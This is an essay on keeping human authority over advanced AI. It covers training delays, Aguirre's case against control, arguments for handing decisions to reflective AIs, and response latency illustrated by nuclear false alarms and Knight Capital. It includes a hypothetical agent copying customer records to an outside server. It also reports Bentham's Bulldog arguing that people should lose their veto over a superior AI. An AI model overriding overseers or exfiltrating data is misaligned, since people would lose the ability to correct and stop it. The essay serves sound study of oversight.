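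That criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how to control far more capable AI before anyone builds it, since nobody expects to manage that in two weeks. But the two or three days measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic achieves with the six weeks. If its engineers make the weights harder to steal, that protection lasts whether or not the next model is delayed. Two weeks may also be enough for evaluators to notice an obvious fault in a new model before that model starts working on its successor. Lifland calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and thinks it useful as practice, though the group would like the wait to be longer.

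### Rivals that do not wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considers six weeks "very substantial". If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival delayed two models in a row by six weeks each, it would lose almost all of its lead.

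If a training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, as Lifland estimates, it may not hurt Anthropic much in the race, but it also gives the rest of the world very little extra time. A delay long enough to give people an extra year would give competitors an extra year too, if Anthropic acted alone.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might react differently to a delay that let a rival take the lead.

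Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as the organisers of a public statement in November that called it "not a safe AI company" pointed out, according to The Next Web. Those commitments were stronger than the later delay, which Anthropic chose for itself and can reverse at any time. Outsiders therefore cannot count on another delay, though a voluntary one may be the most a company will do while its competitors are free to continue.

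Companies that agree to wait together face a legal risk. Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, and companies that agreed to slow down would be doing that, whatever their purpose. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. A legal duty to wait would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

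The industry is also divided. The heads of rival AI companies backed Amodei's proposal, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down two days before it appeared, as Parekh reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Parekh agrees with Huang. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down, though that does not make Huang wrong.

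Competition also pushes organisations to cut internal delays. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that once AI can decide quickly, institutions will treat human deliberation as inefficient and remove it. Each time they bypass people, those people lose some of the skill and standing they would need to question the next decision, which makes handing over more decisions look even more sensible. Elections and votes continue, but people eventually can't challenge what the machines decide. No one has to intend this, and every step may look reasonable to the people taking it.

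In a hypothetical permit office, three officials spend a week on each building application. An AI system then starts drafting the decisions in a minute, and the officials begin to sign them the same day. After two years, the office replaces two of the officials with a part-time clerk, who has the right to refuse a permit but has never assessed an application without the system. If someone then proposes restoring the week of review, the office has nobody who could use it.

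There are already signs of this pressure, such as the exception in California's SB 833 for cases where approval would be disruptive. Luuk also warns that companies have an incentive to weaken any approval gate that slows them down. Sahoo's own evidence is weaker because it comes from a simulation whose equations Sahoo chose. In the simulation, safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. This shows what would follow if institutions behaved as the equations assume, but not that they will.

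Sahoo proposes making some slowness compulsory. People would have to deliberate about certain high-impact decisions even if an AI system could decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they do not use it. Institutions that work on preventing disasters would get constitutionally protected budgets, so that they could keep their staff when a crisis drew attention elsewhere. Sahoo admits that this would waste money. The proposal also gives a reason for waiting that is separate from catching errors, which is to preserve people's judgement. However, waiting will not do this if officials just let the time run out.

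### Coordinated delay

Supporters of pacing answer the objection about rivals by asking everyone to wait at once, as traders now must when a share price moves too far. The employees' July letter asked for the means to do this internationally. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and several co-founders signed it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.

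A government can impose the same wait on every company in its country, but it has to decide what to measure. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so people could dispute whether a new model qualifies. The AI Futures Project favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure. This limit is closer to the price alarm on a stock exchange, though inspectors would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same machines.

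In the longer run, AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. *How to pace the US frontier* describes a regime in which independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's work and the government enforces a ceiling, for example less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that used its whole allowance every month would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), and other companies would add to that risk. The group acknowledges that this regime would need more preparation and might be hard to run competently. Assessors would also need far better methods than they have now to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk.

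Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much delay is necessary. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because AI will bring great benefits. Amodei also points to the harm delay can do, writing in the September essay that their father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Lifland replies that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If only the United States slowed down, China would therefore catch up before the risk was very low.

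For that reason the AI Futures Project wants an agreement with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose a verified halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China.

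Such an agreement needs verification more than trust. A stock exchange can detect a trade made during a halt immediately, because the trade has to go through its own system. A government that suspects another of secretly training a model would have to look for evidence, perhaps by inspecting data centres or tracking chips. If inspectors took six months to discover a violation, a country that cheated could gain six months, roughly the smaller estimate of America's present lead over China.

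Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for an agreement with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the United States should then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. China's progress would then determine how long Americans could wait, even if they needed more time to understand what they were building.

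## The case that people cannot keep authority over far more capable AI

Supporters of pacing hope that people can stay in charge of advanced AI if they have enough time to understand it. Others doubt that any amount of time would be enough once AI is far more capable than people. Aguirre concludes that nobody should build such systems, while supporters of handoff conclude that people should build them carefully and then let them make the major decisions.

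### Aguirre's case against control

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre says meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, keep its behaviour within limits, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The last two are closest to decision authority, but someone who can't follow what a system is doing won't know when to do either.

Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not control a superintelligence. First, anyone who tried to restrain it would face a faster and more strategic opponent, whatever restrictions were in place at the start. Second, it would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless, even if it were perfectly aligned. Third, competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more to AI and to neglect controls.

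The argument from conflict is much weaker if developers solve alignment, and the argument from competition is much weaker if governments can make everyone accept the same limits. The difference in speed and complexity would remain in either case, so it matters most for human authority.

### The executive at one-fiftieth speed

Aguirre illustrates this difference with a human chief executive whose fast-growing company runs 50 times faster than the executive does. An eight-hour day for the executive is 400 hours for the company, or ten 40-hour weeks. A year for the company is 7.3 days for the executive. If the executive takes ten minutes to answer a question, the employee who asked it waits more than eight hours.

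A factor of fifty is within the range that some developers expect. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* puts the speed of powerful AI at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow it down. Even at ten times human speed, the company would do two weeks of work during the executive's working day.

The executive can lose control without the company rebelling. Jack Clark (2025) of Anthropic explains in *Import AI 435* that the company develops well-meaning ways to "route around" someone so slow and so often absent. Suppose a customer needs an answer within one company day, which is 29 minutes for the executive. The executive is asleep, so the staff decide, and they decide well. Next time they don't ask. They begin to send the executive only the largest questions, each with a summary and a recommendation that is usually right. After a few company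 years, which is a few weeks for the executive, the executive mostly approves what the company has already settled.

A loyal system also has to know what the people it serves want. In an interactive version of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newly created AI devoted to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week, but the AI still has to make many judgements alone. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that it would be hard to give a superintelligent system sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey them. An ant colony that could give people orders might ask for sugar, but it could not say what it wanted from a change in planning law, even one that would put a car park on top of its nest.

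Some AI companies hope that each generation of AI can align the next. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre imagines a fern trying to get General Motors to do what it wants in the same way. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Every step might seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its executives and shareholders already care about ferns and children.

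Comparing people to a fern makes human control look more hopeless than the argument justifies. Unlike ferns, people have plans and language, and they can write down what they want, measure whether they are getting it and build tools to help them check. The slow executive is a fairer comparison, because the executive is as clever as the staff and still struggles.

### Not building it

*Control Inversion* recommends no policies, but *Keep the Future Human*, which Aguirre published in March 2025, does. It asks governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. The essay's executive summary lists four measures:

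- Developers would have to account for the computing power they use.
- Governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system.
- Developers of systems that combine all three traits would face strict liability for harm.
- Rules would become stricter as the risk increased.

The cap on running AI is directly relevant to the problem of the slow executive because it limits how fast a system can operate as well as how capable it can become. Companies could still build "tool AI", which may be very powerful but lacks the full combination of traits. Aguirre leaves open building more independent systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and knows how to do so safely.

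Aguirre accepts in the essay that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, but opposes building it mainly because competition and AI's ability to improve itself would soon push it beyond that level. *Control Inversion* also allows that people might control a superintelligence made of formally verified parts (software whose behaviour its makers have proved mathematically) if they expanded its abilities gradually and with extreme care. Aguirre's conclusion therefore depends partly on a forecast that nobody will stop at the manageable level or take that much care.

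### Control as getting what one wants

The slow executive has plainly lost control of the company's daily business, but that may not be the control that matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over other things is not enough for this, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. It is not always necessary either, because people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems that help to provide it.

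On this view, control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of each part of the system must fit the overall aim. Control also comes in levels, so an executive may lose control of prices and hiring while keeping control of the company's purpose.

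Aguirre applies the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, differently from Chin and colleagues. In Aguirre's rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom, which no person could have for a superintelligence. Chin and colleagues require enough capacity to handle the disturbances that could keep someone from reaching their goals. A thermostat cannot track every molecule of air in a house, but one dial is enough if the owner only wants the house to be warm. The number of dials people need therefore depends on how much they want to decide.

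This is a good answer to Aguirre's claim that control is meaningless, but it does not make control easy. Chin and colleagues do not count bringing about a goal as control if it would have come about anyway, which is why humanity does not control the sunrise. If a superintelligence gave people good lives regardless of what they asked for, they would be fortunate but not in control. Control also requires sensing and intervening fast enough. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, points out that a controller who is too slow to react has to act on predictions, and people may predict a fast and complex AI system badly.

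People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the examples of workers who lose their skills through long reliance on AI and courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, neither of which requires superintelligence.

### Slow owners of fast organisations

Shareholders usually vote once a year and voters choose a government every few years, while companies and ministries act every day. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes the related objection that people own software far superior to them and do not generally lose power to it. Central banks show how people can keep authority over others who know more than they do. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislators know less than central bankers about monetary policy. But with help from staff economists, they can tell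 whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them.

The comparison does not hold for the people who do the checking. Auditors, journalists and judges work at about the same speed as the organisations they watch and are about as clever as the people who run them. A slow executive could hire auditors who work at company speed, but if the company consists of AI systems, those auditors would have to be AI as well, and the executive would then need some way to check them. Ordinary software is also a poor comparison, because a payroll program does not choose new tasks for itself or look for ways to finish while its owner is asleep.

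The executive can still stop the company. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for running organisations of AI agents, reports from trial walkthroughs that work sometimes moved ahead while a person was still deliberating. Pausing the agents prevented this by temporarily tying them to human speed. How much that costs depends on how often it happens. If the company works for w of its own hours between decisions, and each decision takes the executive d hours while the company stands still, its average speed as a multiple of the executive's is

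w / (w/50 + d)

Suppose each decision takes an hour. If the company stops for a decision after every 400 hours of work, it still runs at about 44 times the executive's speed. If it stops after every 50 hours, it runs at 25 times the executive's speed, and if it stops after every five hours, about 4.5 times. The executive can therefore reserve only the largest decisions without slowing the company much, but insisting on approving everything would take away most of its speed, much as Luuk's authorisation delays did to the more intelligent searcher.

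Pausing gives the executive time but not understanding. *Relic* treats these as separate problems, because someone may fully understand an issue and still be too slow. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also distinguishes having the time to intervene from having the authority. Having time without understanding is harder to fix than being too slow. Although an hour may be plenty for deciding whether to open a factory, even a year might not be enough to judge a plan that rests on reasoning no person can follow.

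Aguirre is therefore right that people could not direct a much faster system in detail. But the example of the slow executive does not show that people would lose authority over a few large decisions, provided the company cannot proceed without their approval and they can judge what they are deciding. People may be unable to judge even those decisions if the system is superintelligent.

### The case for handing decisions over

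In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also expects AI to outmatch people, but welcomes this. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a blogger who wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post.

The essay predicts that AI will surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim to make AI compassionate and honest, whereas human evolution was not guided toward those traits. A superintelligent system could answer hard factual questions, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting most of them on competition. During very rapid technological change, it could respond to threats that develop too fast for any person to decide what to do.

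Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to be "reflective", meaning that it changes its values in response to good moral arguments. Almost every past society did things that people now consider monstrous, and it would be surprising if ours were the first exception. An AI that preserved present-day values might therefore preserve our moral mistakes. For example, people give almost no weight to the suffering of wild animals, mostly because they have never thought about it.

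Moral mistakes could also become far more serious. Philosophers disagree, for example, about creating enormous numbers of people whose lives are only slightly happy. On one theory the result could be the best possible world, while on another it would be worse than nothing. The essay compares a future shaped by the correct values, one shaped by a compromise among reasonable values, and one with no overall moral aim, like the present. The author guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before. If so, a future without handoff would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the guess explains why the author would give up so much human control.

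If there are no moral facts to discover, the AI would look for a compromise. Suppose that after careful reflection half of humanity would accept one moral theory, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third. The AI would then decide as a parliament would if its seats were divided among the theories in those proportions.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a gradual handover. Before an AI makes most critical decisions, there should be strong evidence that it has no hidden aims. It should also be vastly more intelligent than people, very good at philosophy, stable in its preferences and willing to revise its values. It should already have done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. For a time, people would make the major decisions in consultation with it. According to the essay, today's models lack the necessary consistency.

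Handing authority to AI systems might even slow events down. Systems that shared human values would have the same reasons as people to avoid a reckless pace of development. They might also be better at negotiating a slowdown, especially if each side could inspect the other's software. But a slowdown would reduce the need for very fast decisions, which is one of the main reasons to hand over authority. The argument from speed therefore supports a temporary transfer better than a permanent one.

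### A veto for people

Bentham's Bulldog does not think people should keep a veto after this trial period. A beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make Carlsen play worse. People would also be most likely to reject the moral advice they most needed, because they have already made the moral changes they found easy to accept.

The chess example assumes that blocking a good move costs about as much as allowing a bad one. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision and D the cost of blocking a right one. Suppose the AI is right 99 times in 100, and a human reviewer blocks half of its wrong decisions but also a tenth of its right ones. The veto is worth having if

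0.01 × 0.5 × H > 0.99 × 0.1 × D

which means that H must be more than about 20 times D. Few routine decisions meet that condition, but an irreversible one might if waiting another month would do little harm. A much worse judge can therefore still be a useful check on a better one. The benefit shrinks as the decisions become harder to follow. If the reviewer could not tell right decisions from wrong ones at all, H would have to be more than 99 times D.

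### Taking away people's say

Handoff would leave people without a say in most of the decisions that shape their future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more beings than handoff would. Handoff could happen by giving digital minds political rights, since they would eventually outnumber human voters. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that democracy may matter only because it tends to produce good decisions. People already leave many decisions to elected representatives, and nobody thinks the public should vote on how to develop cancer treatments.

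The argument about digital minds depends on their being conscious, which is uncertain, and on somebody creating huge numbers of them. It is a good reason to protect such minds if they exist, but a human government could do that by law. The solar system compromise would give people a great deal, but they would depend on the AI to honor it. The comparisons with representatives and medicine leave out that voters can remove a representative and that a patient can refuse a treatment experts recommend.

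### Judgements that people can check

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI will make better decisions than people, partly on the grounds that current models are already friendlier and more reflective. If Claude were consistent enough to be president, the author would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This is one person's impression, and someone with different political views might judge the models' answers quite differently.

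The essay compares the trial period, in which people would decide in consultation with AI, to a stage in chess when a person working with a program could beat a stronger program. Chess players could tell when that stage was over, because every game has a result.

People can check some judgements that they could not make as well themselves. They can see whether a predicted event happens, and doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, so it is reasonable to rely on AI for such questions once it has a good record. People have no comparable way to check answers to moral questions. An AI system might correctly forecast that closing a coal mine would cut pollution and eliminate 800 jobs, but a better forecast would not settle whether the government should close it.

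### Checking an AI before handing over power

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that professional philosophers could judge whether AI has become better at philosophy than the best humans. People could check the AI for hidden aims by examining its internal workings or watching how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Once they trusted its philosophical ability, they could ask it whether objective moral truths exist.

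This would probably catch a system that argued badly. It would be less useful for the decisions that are supposed to justify handoff, in which the AI reaches a conclusion that most people reject. If the AI concluded that humanity should give up most of its farmland for the sake of insects, the examiners might be unable to tell whether that was a moral discovery or a malfunction. A long record of agreeing with philosophers on easier questions would not settle which it was.

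Judging a superintelligent system by its results has a similar problem. Rost points out that the system could anticipate and shape the measures people use. People would then have to ask whether those measures still captured what they cared about, and the system might understand that better than any person.

To prevent one company's AI from promoting narrow interests, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments act only when leading models from several companies agree, with outside investigators watching for collusion. This would help against a flaw in a single model, but less against a mistake that several models share, as they might if the companies had trained them on similar material with similar methods.

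### Taking the power back

In an essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that early handoffs of control to AI should be reversible through a legal process that would let people take it back, much as a constitutional convention can. He adds that human rule is not obviously safer, because people have kept harmful institutions in place for a very long time. But human rulers die, lose elections and lose wars. A superintelligence might face none of these limits, so a mistaken handoff could last much longer than a bad government.

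Rost recalls that in 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. The office gave him great power but required him to give it up within six months. He resolved the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among them and would have suffered if he had refused to leave. A superintelligence would have much less to fear from people who wanted their power back.

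A far more capable AI that held power might give it back because it was aligned, but people would then depend on alignment having worked, and they need protection in case it fails. The AI might have a design that it could not escape however capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated one. Rost considers another possibility, that the AI might decide through its own reasoning to accept correction because doing so preserved people's trust. That would be welcome, but people could not count on it. To take the power back, they would also need officials, judges and engineers who could still do the work, and the permit office that replaced its experts with a part-time clerk suggests how easily institutions lose such people.

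### The right to govern

Even a wise and reversible AI government would need a right to rule. Rost examines a modest form of AI government, in which a superintelligent system has authority over a defined task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job. The arrangement still has structural failures on four of six tests.

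| Test | Question | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
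| Subsidiarity | Does it stay within the tasks that others cannot do? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

The outcome for subsidiarity is similar to that in the story of the slow executive. The system does its first job well, so legislatures vote to give it another. In a crisis it exceeds its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the action worked. Each extension may be democratic and sensible, but together they leave elected bodies with little to decide.

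The legitimacy problem comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot yet see from reasoning that no human mind could follow. Better tools might reveal the first kind, but the second would remain a problem even if people had complete access to it. An AI system that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of the advantage it was given power for.

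Good results alone do not establish that an AI should have authority either. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows more therefore has a right to command. Wisconsin's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2016. It let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting it determine the sentence.

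Rost draws on Philip Pettit's account of non-domination. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere in one's life. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master can still interfere at will. On this view, people under a benevolent superintelligence would be unfree if they could not effectively challenge it, however well it treated them. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that this lack of freedom is a small loss if it avoids terrible moral errors.

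Rost argues that under a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because all three depend on people being able to evaluate what the system does. Ordinary institutions often fail one of these tests and pass others. A central bank, for example, may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still replace its leaders. Losing all three at once is a serious difficulty for handoff, since people could not rely on one safeguard to make up for the loss of another.

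Because Rost's tests come from democratic theory, one could object that a superintelligent ruler is bound to fail them. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so not every unelected authority fails them. That is true, but someone who values democracy only for its results could still reject the tests for legitimacy and non-domination. That person would need some other way to know whether the results were good.

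Supporters of handoff can find their best argument in the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they cannot reconstruct its reasoning. They must still be able to judge its record. Rost therefore suggests limiting any AI given such authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Some medical and economic decisions might qualify, because people can see whether patients recover and whether prices hold steady. The moral choices that Bentham's Bulldog most wants to hand off would be much harder to include.

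## How much time the decisions leave

People who can judge an AI system's decisions well may still be too late to stop a bad one. This is the objection from latency, the delay between a problem and the response to it. To stop a bad decision, a person has to act before the critical decision point, which may be nine seconds or nine weeks away. They don't have to be as fast as the machine, although people often describe the problem as a race between a machine that acts in milliseconds and a person who needs minutes.

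### The five parts of response time

Before a human decision can stop anything, somebody has to notice the problem and reach a person with the authority to act. That person has to understand what is happening and decide what to do, and the decision then has to take effect. Let n, r, u, d and e be the times these five parts take, and let T be the time from the start of the problem to the critical decision point. An interrupt works only if

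n + r + u + d + e < T

Suppose an agent starts copying a company's customer records to an outside server, and the copy will take 20 minutes. An engineer notices the unusual traffic after 5 minutes and needs 10 more to reach the head of security. The head of security spends 15 minutes working out what the agent is doing and 5 deciding to cut it off. Cutting it off takes another minute, so the agent stops after 36 minutes, 16 minutes after it copied the last record.

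The company then prepares for the next time:

| Part | Minutes before | Minutes after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 | 1 | An alarm detects unusual traffic |
| Reaching someone | 10 | 2 | A person on duty has the authority to act |
| Understanding | 15 | 15 | Nothing |
| Deciding | 5 | 1 | The company has agreed a rule for such cases |
| Taking effect | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Total | 36 | 20 | |

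The company has cut 16 minutes and is still too late, because the copy finishes just as the agent stops. Training and better displays would also help staff understand the problem faster if it resembled one they had seen before, but they would help much less with a new kind of problem. The alarm may miss new kinds of problems too, since it detects only what its designers thought of.

A better solution is to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. If the person on duty is allowed to stop it as soon as the alarm sounds, the response takes 5 minutes, and the investigation can take all day. The company will sometimes interrupt a legitimate job, but that is worthwhile when stopping is safe and causes little disruption, as with a copying job but not an aircraft's autopilot.

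These are typical times, but an interrupt also has to work when the person on duty is slower than usual. If that person answers within two minutes on nine nights out of ten but takes half an hour on the tenth, the company will lose the records on the tenth night.

With an approval gate, the agent's request brings in a person, so nobody needs to notice anything. The other four parts still take the unprepared company 31 minutes, but no records leave during that time.

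### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Soviet satellites had signalled a US missile launch, and they soon signalled four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether the attack was real.

An American missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet radars might give leaders up to 15 minutes to respond, and that the new satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov decided that the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began.

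In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov remembers being "only 50/50" about his decision. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts that five missiles seemed too few for the all-out American attack he had learned to expect, and that he did not fully trust such a new system. Soviet radar had not confirmed a launch either, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds. If the radars gave 15 minutes' warning of a 30-minute flight, they would have shown nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack. Petrov did not know he had been right until 23 minutes had passed. The satellite had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for a missile's exhaust.

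The decision to retaliate was not Petrov's, though many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, played down Petrov's role in the same Los Angeles Times article, arguing that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars before launching. Waiting would have left them about 15 of the 30 minutes. Nobody knows how they would have reacted if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

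Petrov had enough time because a launch required a human order and because a slower but more reliable check was coming. If the missiles had been set to launch unless somebody objected, five minutes and a 50/50 guess would have been very little protection.

The Soviet Union later built a system closer to that arrangement. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes "Perimeter", which allowed a few officers in a bunker to launch a retaliatory strike if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. Such a system may give leaders more time, since they no longer have to choose before the first missiles land, but it moves the final decision to a handful of people who will know very little about what has happened. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

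### The American false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. The displays showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces had noticed something was wrong. The radars were working normally but had detected no such missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers held an emergency conference and, less than six minutes after the first alarm, established that the attack was false.

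Six minutes would have been slow in a real attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and less for one launched from a submarine. The former defence secretary Robert Gates wrote in a memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive, that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The conference could therefore have used up nearly all of the president's time. But officers had begun to doubt the alarm within a minute, which mattered more.

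They could do so because some information from the sensors came to them directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and they could compare the two without telephoning anyone. Preparation can therefore shorten the time people need to understand a situation, provided they know beforehand what they will have to ask. Whether an attack is real is a narrow question that people can usually answer with two independent instruments, but it is much harder to prepare for working out what an AI agent is trying to do.

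The officers also had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four incidents in that period led to the next level of conference, and none led to the highest, which would have brought in the president.

Ten fighters took off in response, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he was writing privately to a president who could check what he said.

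Gates tells a more alarming story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called to report the launch of 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980. There was a false alarm on each date, and both times officers at the command posts saw within minutes that the data made no sense. The reasons for doubting the warning took longer to reach Brzezinski than the warning itself.

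Procedures can greatly affect how long it takes to reach someone. In March 1980 a Soviet training launch briefly seemed to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reports joining the emergency call within a minute of its start, and the call ended after five minutes. Even with contact that fast, there is almost no time to think. After an earlier false alarm about a missile launched off Oregon, Odom had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

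The Americans also deliberately slowed one response. A faulty chip caused two more false alarms in June 1980, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer had been told to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. After the false alarms, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them, under most conditions. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD built a separate site for testing software to prevent a repeat of the 1979 error.

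### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had more time than the missile-warning officers and a much simpler decision to make, but it failed to stop its software. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC, the American markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

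A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. That server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had stopped the program from detecting when it had filled an order. When the market opened, the server kept sending the same orders, turning 212 customer orders into four million trades.

Knight had a chance to notice the fault before any of this happened. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw huge holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading.

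By then the right people knew that something was badly wrong. They spent most of the next 45 minutes trying to find out what it was, while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too and increased the losses.

The harm at Knight did not become irreversible at one moment. It grew for as long as the trading continued, so the sensible calculation is

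harm = cost per minute × response time

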